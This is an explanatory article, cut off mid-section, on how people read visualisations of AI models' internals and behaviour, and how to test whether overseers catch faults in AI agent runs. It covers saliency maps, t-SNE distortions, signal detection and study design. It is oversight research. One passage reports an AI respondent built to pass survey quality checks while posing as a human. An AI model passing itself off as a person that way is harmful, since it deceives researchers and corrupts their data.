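# How accurately people read visualisations of AI models' behaviour and internals

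## What people are shown, and where a misreading can arise

A visualisation of an AI model is a picture of what the model does, or of the numbers inside it, that a person can inspect. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, distinguished pictures of a model's structure, such as the branches of a decision tree, from pictures of its behaviour, which relate inputs to outputs without showing the model's internals. Developers use both to look for faults. There are also proposals to let people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) quickly, by looking at symbols and maps instead of reading everything the agents write. In all these uses, a person can reach a wrong conclusion because the picture misrepresents the model or because they misread the picture.

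### Three texts, four numbers each

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of small computing units. The number that a unit produces for a given input is its activation, and a list of these is an activation vector. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but four will do here. Suppose that a model reads three short messages and that four of its units respond like this (the figures are invented):

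| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The payment went through" | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B: "The transfer succeeded" | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| C: "I deleted the backup" | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Each row can also serve as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an item so that it can be compared with others. The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. A and B differ by 1 in every column, so the distance between them is 2, while C is about 13 from either. By this measure, the two messages about money are much closer to each other than to the deletion.

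Units 1 and 2 add up to 14 for A, 14 for B and only 1 for C, so their sum looks like a detector of money changing hands. Researchers call a unit or combination of units a feature when they think it represents one recognisable property of the input. In large models a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. People still have to guess what each feature represents, and from these three texts, the "money" feature could just as well be a detector of messages without the word "I".

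The same twelve numbers can be shown in several forms. A glyph is a small symbol whose parts each encode one measurement. If each text is a star with four spokes, one per unit, A and B look nearly the same and C points the other way. A map shows the texts as dots, with A and B 2 centimetres apart and C about 13 centimetres from both. Any three items fit on a flat page with every distance exact, but four items that are all equally far from one another do not, because they form a pyramid and flattening it changes some of the distances. A projection is a method for turning long lists of numbers into positions on a flat page, and the common ones (PCA, t-SNE, UMAP) differ in what they distort.

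A page of top-activating examples sorts the texts by their values in one column. For unit 3, "I deleted the backup" comes first with 9, far ahead of the others, and the reader has to work out whether the unit responds to deletion, to backups or to the first person. A dashboard combines several charts or examples on one page. One chart might count the messages in which unit 3 exceeds 5, which is one in this case. An overseer can see from the count that something happened, but can't see the text that would explain it. The glyph shows all four numbers, though the reader has to make the comparison by eye, and the map shows the distances without the units that caused them.

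These forms are in regular use. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) reviewed 200 papers on visualisation for machine learning and found scatterplots or projections in 115 and glyphs, icons or thumbnails in 63. A newer tool, *ConceptViz* (2025), combines several forms on one screen for exploring a language model's sparse-autoencoder features: a map of feature clusters, the inputs that activate a feature, and a control for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation and watching the output change.

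### From the model to the display, and from the display to the reader

Errors can arise when software turns a model into a picture, when a person interprets that picture, or at both steps. A picture's faithfulness is how well it matches the model, regardless of who looks at it.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, isolated the reader's contribution to misreading. They used saliency maps, in which the colour behind each word shows how much the word counted in the model's decision. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from reviews, shaded in reds, and rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The scores behind the colours were random and drawn afresh for every participant, so the quality of a model could not affect the answers. The colours matched the scores exactly, so readers needed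 only the shade to rate a word.

Shade had by far the largest influence on the 7,500 ratings, but the ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. The rise is probably because longer words sit in larger coloured boxes. One participant's opinion also affected a rating. They gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why a full stop would matter. The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people, and again with 60 people when the colours came from integrated gradients, a real scoring method, applied to a model that classifies sentiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with Wikipedia texts and a different scoring method. There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so these experiments show that irrelevant properties change people's answers, but they cannot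 measure what share of the answers were wrong. The effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues showed the same kind of scores as bars instead of colours.

A careful reader can also read a map correctly and still be misled by it. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) gives an example using an image classifier trained on ten categories of photograph, including deer, trucks and cars. Liu and colleagues gave the classifier ordinary test photographs and pictures of textures, which belong to none of the ten categories, and used t-SNE to map the activation vectors. Some of the textures landed inside the tidy clusters for deer, trucks and cars. A reader who sees a texture's dot in the deer cluster and concludes that the model treats the picture much like a deer has read the map correctly. In the original activation vectors,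 however, those textures resemble both the familiar photographs and the other textures.

The cause lies in how t-SNE works. It has no fixed formula that sends a given list of numbers to a given spot. It positions all the dots together, by searching for the arrangement in which similarities on the page best match similarities in the original numbers. To see what this does to an in-between item, Liu and colleagues froze a finished map and asked where one additional item x would go. The answer is the position y at which its mismatch with all the other dots, L(y; x), is smallest:

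f(x) = argmin over y of L(y; x)

In a simulation, x moves in a straight line from the centre of one cluster of points to the centre of another that overlaps it. Near the halfway mark, the mismatch has two separate low points on the map, one in each cluster, and x's dot jumps from one to the other between 47 and 48 per cent of the way. The map therefore places an item that is half one thing and half another in one cluster or the other, not between them.

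Liu and colleagues propose a warning score that measures how far a dot moves when its input changes moderately. On three clusters, the score distinguished misplaced textures from proper members with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This makes it useful as a warning, but it is far from solving the problem. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives a more severe example from biology. t-SNE and UMAP draw much the same clusters for real single-cell measurements as for an artificial data set whose points are nearly all the same distance apart, like the corners of the pyramid above but in many more dimensions.

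Neither of these two works on maps showed its pictures to readers, and neither needed to for this point. Replacing colours with bars fixed the saliency display, but no choice of dot size or colour, and no amount of practice, would let someone see that a texture is in the wrong cluster. This matters to anyone who commissions a reading test, because if the test asks which cluster a dot belongs to and scores the answer against the map, readers of the texture map will do very well even where the map puts a texture in the wrong cluster.

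### Reading, understanding, trusting and catching a fault

A chart from Krause and colleagues shows how far apart these four can lie. Their system, Prospector, helps analysts to examine models that predict disease from health records, and one of its charts plots predicted risk against blood glucose. It uses a calculation called partial dependence:

pdp(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(xᵢ), with the glucose of every patient i set to v

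The curve is made by setting the glucose level of all N patients to v, leaving the rest of their records unchanged, and averaging the model's predictions. This is repeated for every v, and the averages are joined up. The curve has a valley, with low predicted risk at the average glucose level, although one would expect risk to climb with glucose.

The chart accurately shows the model's predictions, so a person who says "predicted risk is low at average glucose" has read it correctly. They may even find it reassuring, since average glucose sounds healthy. But a histogram under the curve shows that most patients have exactly the average value, because the software filled in the average wherever a measurement was missing. Understanding the model here means knowing that its behaviour at this value has little to do with glucose and a good deal to do with patients whose glucose nobody recorded.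 To learn this, a reader needs the histogram and some knowledge of how the data were prepared, as well as the curve.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues adopt a standard definition of trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. An attractive page can change that attitude without changing what the person knows. Better understanding should not always increase trust, because someone who has worked out the glucose valley ought to trust that model less. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to create. A questionnaire on how well people feel they understand a model would have counted that overconfidence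 as understanding.

To catch a fault, a person must also have some idea of what a sound model would look like and notice the departure from it unprompted, among many charts that are fine. A clinician can do this without understanding the fault, by reporting that the valley in the glucose chart looks odd while having no idea why it is there. Someone else may miss the valley even though they could explain it well if asked. Krause and colleagues offer the chart as an illustration and did not count how many analysts spot the problem, so it supports the distinction but gives no success rate. Catching faults is what matters for oversight, and a good score for reading or for trust is weak evidence that a person can do it.

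### How often researchers test these tools with people

Of the 200 papers that Chatzimparmpas and colleagues collected, almost all published between 2008 and January 2020, 102 contained no evaluation of the visualisation. Thirty-eight had a standard user study, in which participants solve tasks with the tool while researchers record their accuracy and time, and 12 compared the tool with another. Much of the remaining evidence is feedback that people gave during or after development. In 32 cases it came only from experts in the field of application, in 19 only from machine-learning experts, and in 5 from both.

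In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) reviewed 52 papers from 2010 to 2022 on interactive tools meant to help experts improve a model. All 52 relied on case studies, in which somebody uses the tool and arrives at an insight. About two thirds also collected users' opinions. Only 8 (15.4 per cent) measured how well users performed, and over 60 per cent gave no concrete evidence that the tool had changed anything in the model or its training. The review included only papers with some form of evaluation, so its figures do not show how many tools go untested.

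The lowest figure comes from Suh and colleagues, who searched a large database for papers on explainable AI of every sort, visual or not, and found 18,254. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128, or 0.7 per cent, had carried one out. This is surely an undercount, since the search missed user studies that were not mentioned in the title or abstract, but they point out that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had tested with users. The estimates differ mostly because the reviews covered different sets of papers. For a visual tool, the counts by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues are the closer guide. Of the work they reviewed, about half had some evaluation and about a fifth had a standard user study.

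The tests that exist are small, as is common in visualisation research. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a review of tools that let people work with charts through a language model, found user studies in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. The study of *ConceptViz* also had 12 participants, all computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. The study of *NeuroViz* (2026), a tool that animates the training of a neural network, was larger. Its 31 participants were graduate students who had already studied neural networks, and they tried the tool alongside six others.

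A small test can miss a common misreading. If one reader in five misreads a chart, a random sample of twelve readers has about a 7 per cent chance of including no one who misreads it. With a sample of three, the chance is about 50 per cent, and Suh and colleagues found several evaluations with only two or three experts.

Those experts are also seldom a random sample. Subramonyam and Hullman found several papers in which the people who advised on the design also judged the result, and three in which the authors served as their own expert participants. Many demonstrations used data sets whose patterns were already well known. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, because a tool can come to fit the few insights its makers had in mind. One successful session shows that the tool can help somebody once, but finding out whether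 it helps on average requires many users and many cases, and a comparison with how the same people would have done without it.

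## How to measure whether a display is read correctly

A reading test compares what people conclude from a display with an answer the experimenter already has. Researchers use the word "reading" loosely. In *Pondering the reading of visual representations*, Cabouat, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed the questionnaires that earlier studies had used to ask people how readable a picture was, and found terms such as clutter, speed, confidence and recognisability. They propose defining reading as converting visual encodings into information, meaning data that someone can use for a task. Under that definition, an experimenter can't test reading in general and has to specify the task. Most of the evidence on how to test reading well comes from psychology, survey research and experiments with ordinary charts. Only a few of the studies used displays of AI models.

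### From a decision to a score

Suppose a reviewer is responsible for 1,000 runs of an AI agent (a run is one attempt at a task), and 10 of them contain a serious fault. She doesn't have time to read them all, so she looks at a glyph for each run and decides whether to open the full record. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out what an experimenter must specify to turn such a choice into a testable decision problem. The experimenter must specify an uncertain state (the run is faulty or sound) and its probability before anyone has looked (1 per cent faulty). The problem also needs a signal whose appearance is related to the state (the glyph), a set of actions the reader can take (open or pass), and a scoring rule that assigns points to each combination of action and state.

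Let opening a sound run cost 1 point, passing a faulty one cost 20, and a right decision cost nothing. If the glyph justifies a belief q that the run is faulty, then on average

cost of opening = (1 − q) × 1
cost of passing = q × 20

Opening a run is the better choice whenever q is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A reviewer who opens a run with a 20 per cent chance of a fault has decided well, even though she will find nothing four times out of five. Hullman and colleagues want researchers to judge people against this best response rather than by how the case turned out.

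Participants also have to know the scoring rule. Otherwise, one person opens everything to be safe while another opens very little to save time, and the experimenter may mistake their different guesses about the goal for a difference in skill. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best answer.

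*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) uses the same ingredients to compare visualisations with what an ideal reader could achieve. In the example, a reviewer with no display does best by passing every run, which loses 200 points, whereas opening every run would lose 990. If reviewers who use the glyphs also lose about 200 points, the glyphs have not helped them decide.

Many experiments test small perceptual judgements rather than decisions, in the hope that a display that works best for those judgements will also work best for any task that combines them. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, calls this the "optimistic atomicity assumption" and doubts it, because what people stand to gain or lose affects which facts they need from the display. A glyph that is best for spotting the worst run may be poor for deciding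 whether to shut an agent down. Kale also notes that experiments rarely let people do nothing, although waiting can be sensible for someone with little information.

### Tasks with a known answer

Simple tasks remain useful because they are easy to run and can show which step of reading fails. Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*. They distinguished lookup tasks, in which people read one value from a glyph, from tasks that involve the whole glyph, such as finding one that differs from the rest or grouping similar ones. Five tasks cover most of what an experimenter might want to test in a display of an AI model.

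In value estimation, the reader states a number and the experimenter measures how far off it is. The study of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that visualises the reasoning text of AI models, asked 18 people to estimate what share of the reasoning was verification. Experimenters usually score the absolute error so that one reader's +10 and another's −10 don't cancel out when averaged. The task is good for exposing a bad visual encoding but measures little of the reader's understanding, since people can read a glucose chart correctly without knowing what caused a dip in it.

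Same/different tasks measure which differences people can see. They must include identical pairs, because a reader who always answers "different" would otherwise get a perfect score. A difference that everyone sees may still not matter for the decision.

An odd-one-out task largely removes that habit of answering one way, since the reader has to pick the item that differs from the others in a set of three or more. With three items, a guess is right one time in three. But people may pick the right item for the wrong reason, such as its slightly bigger symbol, and the right answer depends on the similarity measure the experimenter chose. Readers also know that one item is odd, while an overseer usually doesn't know whether anything is.

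Forward simulation asks people to predict what a model will do with a new input, and researchers use it for single network units as well as whole models. It demands more than reading off a value, because the reader has to form some idea of how the model behaves and apply it to a new case. Success at this task may not carry over to real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. In the first experiment, 183 people saw 24 plates of food, together with the true fat content, and predicted the AI's answer. For half of the plates, the AI's explanation was four photographs of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. People predicted correctly 64 per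 cent of the time with either type of explanation, and most preferred the photographs.

In the second experiment people had to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation. This time most preferred the ingredient lists, and they trusted the AI more when it gave them. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with photographs and only 48 per cent with ingredient lists. Forward simulation alone would not have revealed this difference, and choosing by preference in the second experiment would have meant picking the display that was worse at exposing errors. Repeats of both experiments gave the same main results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation,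 whereas people with a decision to make can skip it.

Fault detection is the closest of these tasks to oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection, in which people search for cues and must tell which ones point to a problem. A fair test includes many sound cases and gives no hint about which cases are faulty. If one run in a hundred is faulty, an experimenter needs 4,000 runs to include 40 faults. Making half of the runs faulty would allow a much smaller test, but readers may then flag runs far more readily than they would at work.

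### What to compare the display with

A score of 70 per cent means little without a comparison, and beating chance is a weak test. In the study of *LCIP* (2026), a method that generates images from positions on a map, 15 people matched generated images to real ones. They got 67 of 150 right, or 45 per cent, where guessing would have given 10 per cent. This shows that the images carried some information, but not whether another method would have done better.

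A group with no display shows how well people do on background knowledge alone. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, such a group judged the fat content of plates of food correctly 46 per cent of the time. People who saw only the AI's recommendation reached 68 per cent, and those who also saw explanations reached 74. Explanations helped, though the first two groups had only 18 and 19 members. The AI was right on 75 per cent of the plates, so a person who accepted every recommendation would have done as well as the people who had explanations.

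Plain text is the natural comparison for symbols meant to replace an agent's written record. Fuchs and colleagues found that only seven of 64 papers compared glyphs with a table or text. A display known to work, such as a bar chart, is also worth including, because if people do badly even with bars, the problem is probably in the question or the instructions. All the displays should contain the same information. If the glyph shows four measurements and the text only two, people may do better with the glyph because of the extra measurements.

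The experimenter then has to decide whether each reader sees every display (a within-subjects design) or only one (between-subjects). A within-subjects design compares people with themselves, so differences in ability matter less and fewer readers are needed. However, what people learn from one display may help them with the next. Buçinca and colleagues varied the order of the two explanations across participants to address this. *VizTA* (2025), which tested a conversational aid for reading charts, judged the learning effect too strong for a within-subjects design and split its 24 participants into two groups. In a test of agent displays, showing the same person the same faulty run twice would also be unwise, because they may remember it.

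### Finding readers and teaching them

*Visual Decoding Operators* (2026) describes a typical online procedure. Participants watched a short video about the task, then did two training trials and ten test trials. They were then randomly assigned to one of two display conditions, where they did two more training trials and 48 test trials in random order. They earned $3.10 plus a bonus of up to $2.90 for precision. Training matters when a glyph is unfamiliar, because a test without it partly measures how quickly people can guess what the glyph means.

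Studies should measure readers' prior knowledge separately. The VizTA study admitted only people who scored at least 6 out of 12 on a short chart-reading test, so its findings apply to people with at least that much skill. *Model Literacy* (2026) gave separate scores for reading charts, for knowing how a projection works and for using both together. Its 47 respondents averaged 71 per cent on questions about how t-SNE works but 57 per cent on questions that required them to apply that knowledge to a picture, for instance by not treating a wide gap on the map as a measured distance. Some respondents knew the topics in advance and could revise, so people who see a t-SNE map without preparation may well do worse.

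A newer problem with online recruitment is that a participant may be a program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard quality checks in 6,000 trials. The result does not show how many such programs are taking part in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the danger is overstated, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found no such infiltration yet. Both the reply and that study have authors employed by Prolific, a company that supplies online participants. For a small study of oversight displays, the safest course is to watch at least some of the participants do the task.

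### Whom to leave out

Some people click through an experiment without looking, and attention checks are meant to catch them. Good checks are easy versions of the real task. In the experiments in *Common Fate for Animated Transitions in Visualization* (2019), people grouped objects while two visual cues suggested different groupings. In the check trials the cues agreed, so one grouping was obviously right. In a forward-simulation study of network units, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants had to get every practice trial right within five attempts and pass two of three catch trials. The researchers also excluded people who always chose the same side or who finished implausibly fast or slowly. None of these rules depends on how many of the real questions a person got right.

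A check can easily be too strict. *Causal Support* (2021) had committed in advance to a rule that would have removed 48 per cent of its sample, but instead used the easier of its two checks, which removed 26 per cent. When half of the participants fail, the check is probably measuring how hard the task is. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) used a much looser rule. In it, 118 people each completed 1,200 chart-reading trials. The study dropped only the nine who were off by more than 50 percentage points on over a quarter of the trials in either of two very easy conditions.

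Some researchers go further and exclude everyone who scores below chance, on the grounds that such people cannot have been trying. This biases the result upwards. If a display conveyed nothing and every reader guessed on 20 two-choice questions, readers would average 50 per cent. About 41 per cent of them would get fewer than 10 right by luck, and if the experimenter dropped them, the rest would average about 57 per cent, making the useless display appear to work.

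A score below chance can also be informative. In another task in the LCIP study, people judged whether images were originals and were right 39.67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 34 to 45. People were evidently responding to something in the images but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who takes dark to mean "low" on a scale where it means "high" would produce the same pattern. A display with this effect is dangerous in a way that an illegible one is not, because it leads people to the wrong answer more often than guessing would.

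Excluding people who didn't understand their display also distorts comparisons between displays. Suppose readers who understand a display get 90 per cent of answers right and readers who don't get 50 per cent right. If 80 out of 100 people understand a table and 60 out of 100 understand a map, the average scores are 82 per cent for the table and 74 per cent for the map. If the experimenter excludes everyone who didn't understand their display, both groups score 90 per cent, and the data no longer show that fewer people understand the map. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against selecting or adjusting for anything that the experimental condition may have changed.

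Checks that come before the display avoid that problem, but the results can still be biased. In simulations, *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) finds a substantial bias when researchers keep only the people who pass three imperfect checks. Keeping everyone also biases the result, towards finding no effect, because inattentive people dilute any effect there is. The paper offers a statistical correction. A simpler precaution is to fix the exclusion rule in advance and report the result with and without the exclusions.

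A related mistake is to select people who did badly on one test and treat their better performance on another as a finding. For example, a researcher might claim that people who cannot explain a map still make good decisions with it. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) simulated 200 participants with two weakly related scores, where zero meant chance on each. Those who scored zero or below on the first still averaged 64 on the second, against 101 for the whole group. Part of any very low score is bad luck, which does not repeat on the next test, so these people were bound to do better there. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* applies the same point to selecting individual trials.

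### Hits, false alarms and rare faults

For fault detection, two proportions are needed. The hit rate H is the share of faulty cases that the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound cases that the reader flags. Discriminability combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A reader with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. A reader who flags faulty and sound cases equally often has a d′ of 0.

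The formula comes from a simple model of judgement, in which each run strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. The levels of suspicion form two bell curves, one for sound runs and one, centred higher, for faulty runs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. The basic version assumes that both curves are equally wide. The reader flags any run that seems more suspicious than some cut-off. A better display increases d′ by moving the curves apart, while a warning from the boss changes only the cut-off.

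Of the 1,000 runs, the reviewer flags 8 of the 10 faulty ones (H = 0.80) and 99 of the 990 sound ones (F = 0.10). Her d′ is above 2, which is respectable, but only 8 of her 107 flags (about 7.5 per cent) are right because sound runs are so much more common than faulty ones. The table compares her with a stricter reviewer who has the same d′.

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
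| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Faulty runs flagged, of 10 | 8 | about 4 |
| Sound runs flagged, of 990 | 99 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | about 30% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 139 | about 126 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 | 299 | about 590 |

Both reviewers distinguish faulty runs from sound ones equally well. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is, and *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for calculating the best cut-off from these quantities. Accuracy alone is a poor guide here, because the lenient reviewer judges 89.9 per cent of the runs correctly, while a colleague who never flags anything judges 99 per cent correctly.

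Equal performance can also hide a changed cut-off. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises evaluations of AI decision aids for reporting accuracy and agreement with the AI, which do not show whether the aid changed how much evidence people require. If reviewers catch twice as many faults with a new dashboard, it is worth checking their false-alarm rate (F), because they would also catch more faults if they had only started flagging them on less evidence.

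A published hit rate is often based on very few faults. If readers caught 8 out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. If they caught all of them, the hit rate H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually apply a small correction to keep d′ finite. They should report which correction they used, because with few faults the choice can change d′ noticeably.

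### Speed

People can answer faster by accepting more mistakes, so a shorter response time may mean that a display is easy to read or that people have stopped reading it carefully. In the Model Literacy study, respondents took an average of 34.6 seconds on questions about how t-SNE works and 35.8 seconds on those that also required a picture. Accuracy was 14 points lower on the second set, a difference in difficulty that the response times don't show.

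The inverse efficiency score combines speed and accuracy by dividing the average time of correct answers by the proportion correct. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* gives the example of 900 milliseconds at 90 per cent correct, which scores 1,000. A reader who takes 700 milliseconds and is 70 per cent correct also scores 1,000 but is wrong three times as often, a large difference when the task is checking an agent's work. The balanced integration score partly addresses this problem. As *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* explains, it puts speed and accuracy on a common scale, relative to the average and spread in the data, and gives them equal weight. Equal weight may still be wrong where missing a fault has serious consequences.

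It is better to report time and accuracy side by side. An experimenter can also give everyone the same amount of time and compare accuracy, which suits oversight well because reviewers have a fixed amount of time each day. Of the 64 glyph papers that Fuchs and colleagues reviewed, 42 recorded completion time and all but one recorded accuracy.

### Confidence

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If readers report an average confidence of 85 per cent but get 65 per cent of answers right, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence matters because an overseer who is wrong but sure will not open the record or ask a colleague, as an unsure one could.

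A reader's average confidence can match her overall accuracy even when her confidence is badly calibrated from answer to answer. Suppose she answers 100 two-choice questions. On 50 of them she is 90 per cent sure, and she gets 30 right. On the other 50 she says she is guessing (50 per cent), and she gets 40 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 70 per cent, so her measured overconfidence is zero. Yet she made 20 errors while 90 per cent sure, and she was right more often when she thought she was guessing. A study should therefore report accuracy at each level of stated confidence, as well as the number of confident errors.

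You can detect the problem with a single score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. This reader scores 0.29. Someone equally accurate who said "70 per cent" every time would score 0.21, and even a reader who said "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. The measure is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people cannot expect to improve their score by misreporting their confidence, so it is suitable for setting bonuses.

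Confidence and preference cannot replace a measure of performance. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's confidence was negatively associated with their performance. Asking people to talk while they work can also affect what they say they prefer. Most of the 11 people who did the food task aloud preferred the photographs, as people did in the forward simulation, but unlike those who had made the same decisions in silence. Talking may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

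### How many readers and how many pictures

An experiment on displays samples both people and pictures. Suppose 200 readers each judge the same four agent runs, drawn as glyphs and as text. If the fault in one run happens to produce an unusually long spoke in its glyph, readers will do better with the glyphs for a reason that may not apply to other runs. Adding more readers would only make the experimenter more certain about those four runs.

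Mixed-effects models deal with both samples at once. In plain words, such a model treats the chance of a correct answer as the sum of several contributions:

chance of being right (on a suitable scale) = overall level + effect of the display + skill of this reader + ease of this picture

The model estimates how much readers and pictures vary, and uses both to calculate the uncertainty in the display's effect. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* calls the contributions of individual readers and items random intercepts. Random slopes also allow the display's effect to vary, so that glyphs may help one reader a lot and hinder another. An analysis without these terms treats every answer as independent. The interval of 37 to 53 per cent around the 45 per cent result in LCIP's matching task was calculated this way, although the 150 answers came from only 15 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

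Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for response-time experiments, for instance 40 people with 40 stimuli each. That figure comes from experiments on reading words, and no single number suits every study. *How Many Participants?* cites earlier work in which 20 people with 10 trials each, or 8 people with 50, were enough to detect a large effect of attention. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* explains how to use simulation to work out how many people and stimuli a planned study needs. The researcher simulates data containing the smallest effect worth knowing about, analyses them, and repeats this many times to see how often the analysis detects the effect. If it does so less than about 80 per cent of the time, the usual target, the study needs more people, more stimuli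 or both.

Repeating an experiment with new people is even more convincing. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an experiment in which 410 people judged whether mushrooms were edible with the help of an AI. Visual explanations made their decisions more accurate. The researchers found the same gain among 328 visitors to an arts festival, but some of their results on self-reported trust did not replicate.

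Small studies often find no significant difference between two displays, and readers often take this to mean that the displays are equally good. Shanks describes a psychology study that found no significant correlation between two scores (r = 0.14). The confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62, so the data were compatible with a strong relation as well as with none. He also cites an analysis of 67 experiments, none of which had found that participants were aware of a pattern. Pooled, the experiments showed that participants were slightly aware of it. On average, each experiment had had only about a one in five chance of detecting this.

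To show that two displays are equal for practical purposes, a researcher must say in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 5 percentage points of accuracy. The whole confidence interval for the difference then has to lie between −5 and +5. An interval from −2 to +4 would meet this standard, but one from −10 to +14 would be inconclusive, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

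### A checklist for judging a published study

1. **Decision.** What would a person do differently after reading the display, and did the participants know how the researchers would score them?
2. **Answer key.** Does the right answer come from the model or the data, or only from the picture? In the second case a faithful and an unfaithful display can score equally well.
3. **Task.** Did people have to notice faults unprompted, or did the question point to them?
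4. **Comparison.** Was there a group with plain text or no display, and did every group have the same information?
5. **Readers.** How much did they know beforehand, and how much practice did they get?
6. **Exclusions.** How many people did the researchers drop from each condition, by what rule, and did they fix it in advance? Be wary if the rule uses the score itself.
7. **Errors.** Are there separate figures for hits and false alarms? Recalculate the share of correct flags for the fault rate that you expect in your own work.
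8. **Time.** If one display was faster, was it at least as accurate?
9. **Confidence.** How many wrong answers did people give while they were sure?
10. **Samples.** How many different pictures were there, as well as how many people, and did the analysis allow for both?
11. **Null results.** If the researchers call two displays equal, how wide is the interval for the difference?

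## Choosing what counts as similar

A map made with software such as t-SNE or UMAP depends on somebody's choice of what makes two items alike. Before placing any dots, the software needs a formula that turns two lists of numbers into a single number for how alike they are. If the formula leaves out some property, an item that is unusual only in that property will look ordinary on the map, even if the projection works well and people read it carefully.

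Many tools choose a similarity measure by default. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, compare practice across search engines, recommenders and image models, and find that researchers mostly follow convention in choosing their measure. The evidence below comes largely from image-recognition networks, with some from text search and ordinary charts. None of it comes from records of AI agents.

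### Distance and direction

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance used earlier for the three messages, the square root of the summed squared differences. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow starting at zero and compares only the directions of the arrows:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow, √(Σ xᵢ²). The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

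The two measures can disagree about which items are neighbours. In an invented example, a reviewer describes each run of an agent by the number of files it edited and the number it deleted, both in tens.

| Run | Edits and deletions, in tens | Euclidean distance from P | Cosine similarity to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Q | (5, 0.5) | √(4² + 0.5²) = 4.03 | 5 / 5.02 = 0.995 |
| R | (0.8, 0.6) | √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63 | 0.8 / 1 = 0.80 |

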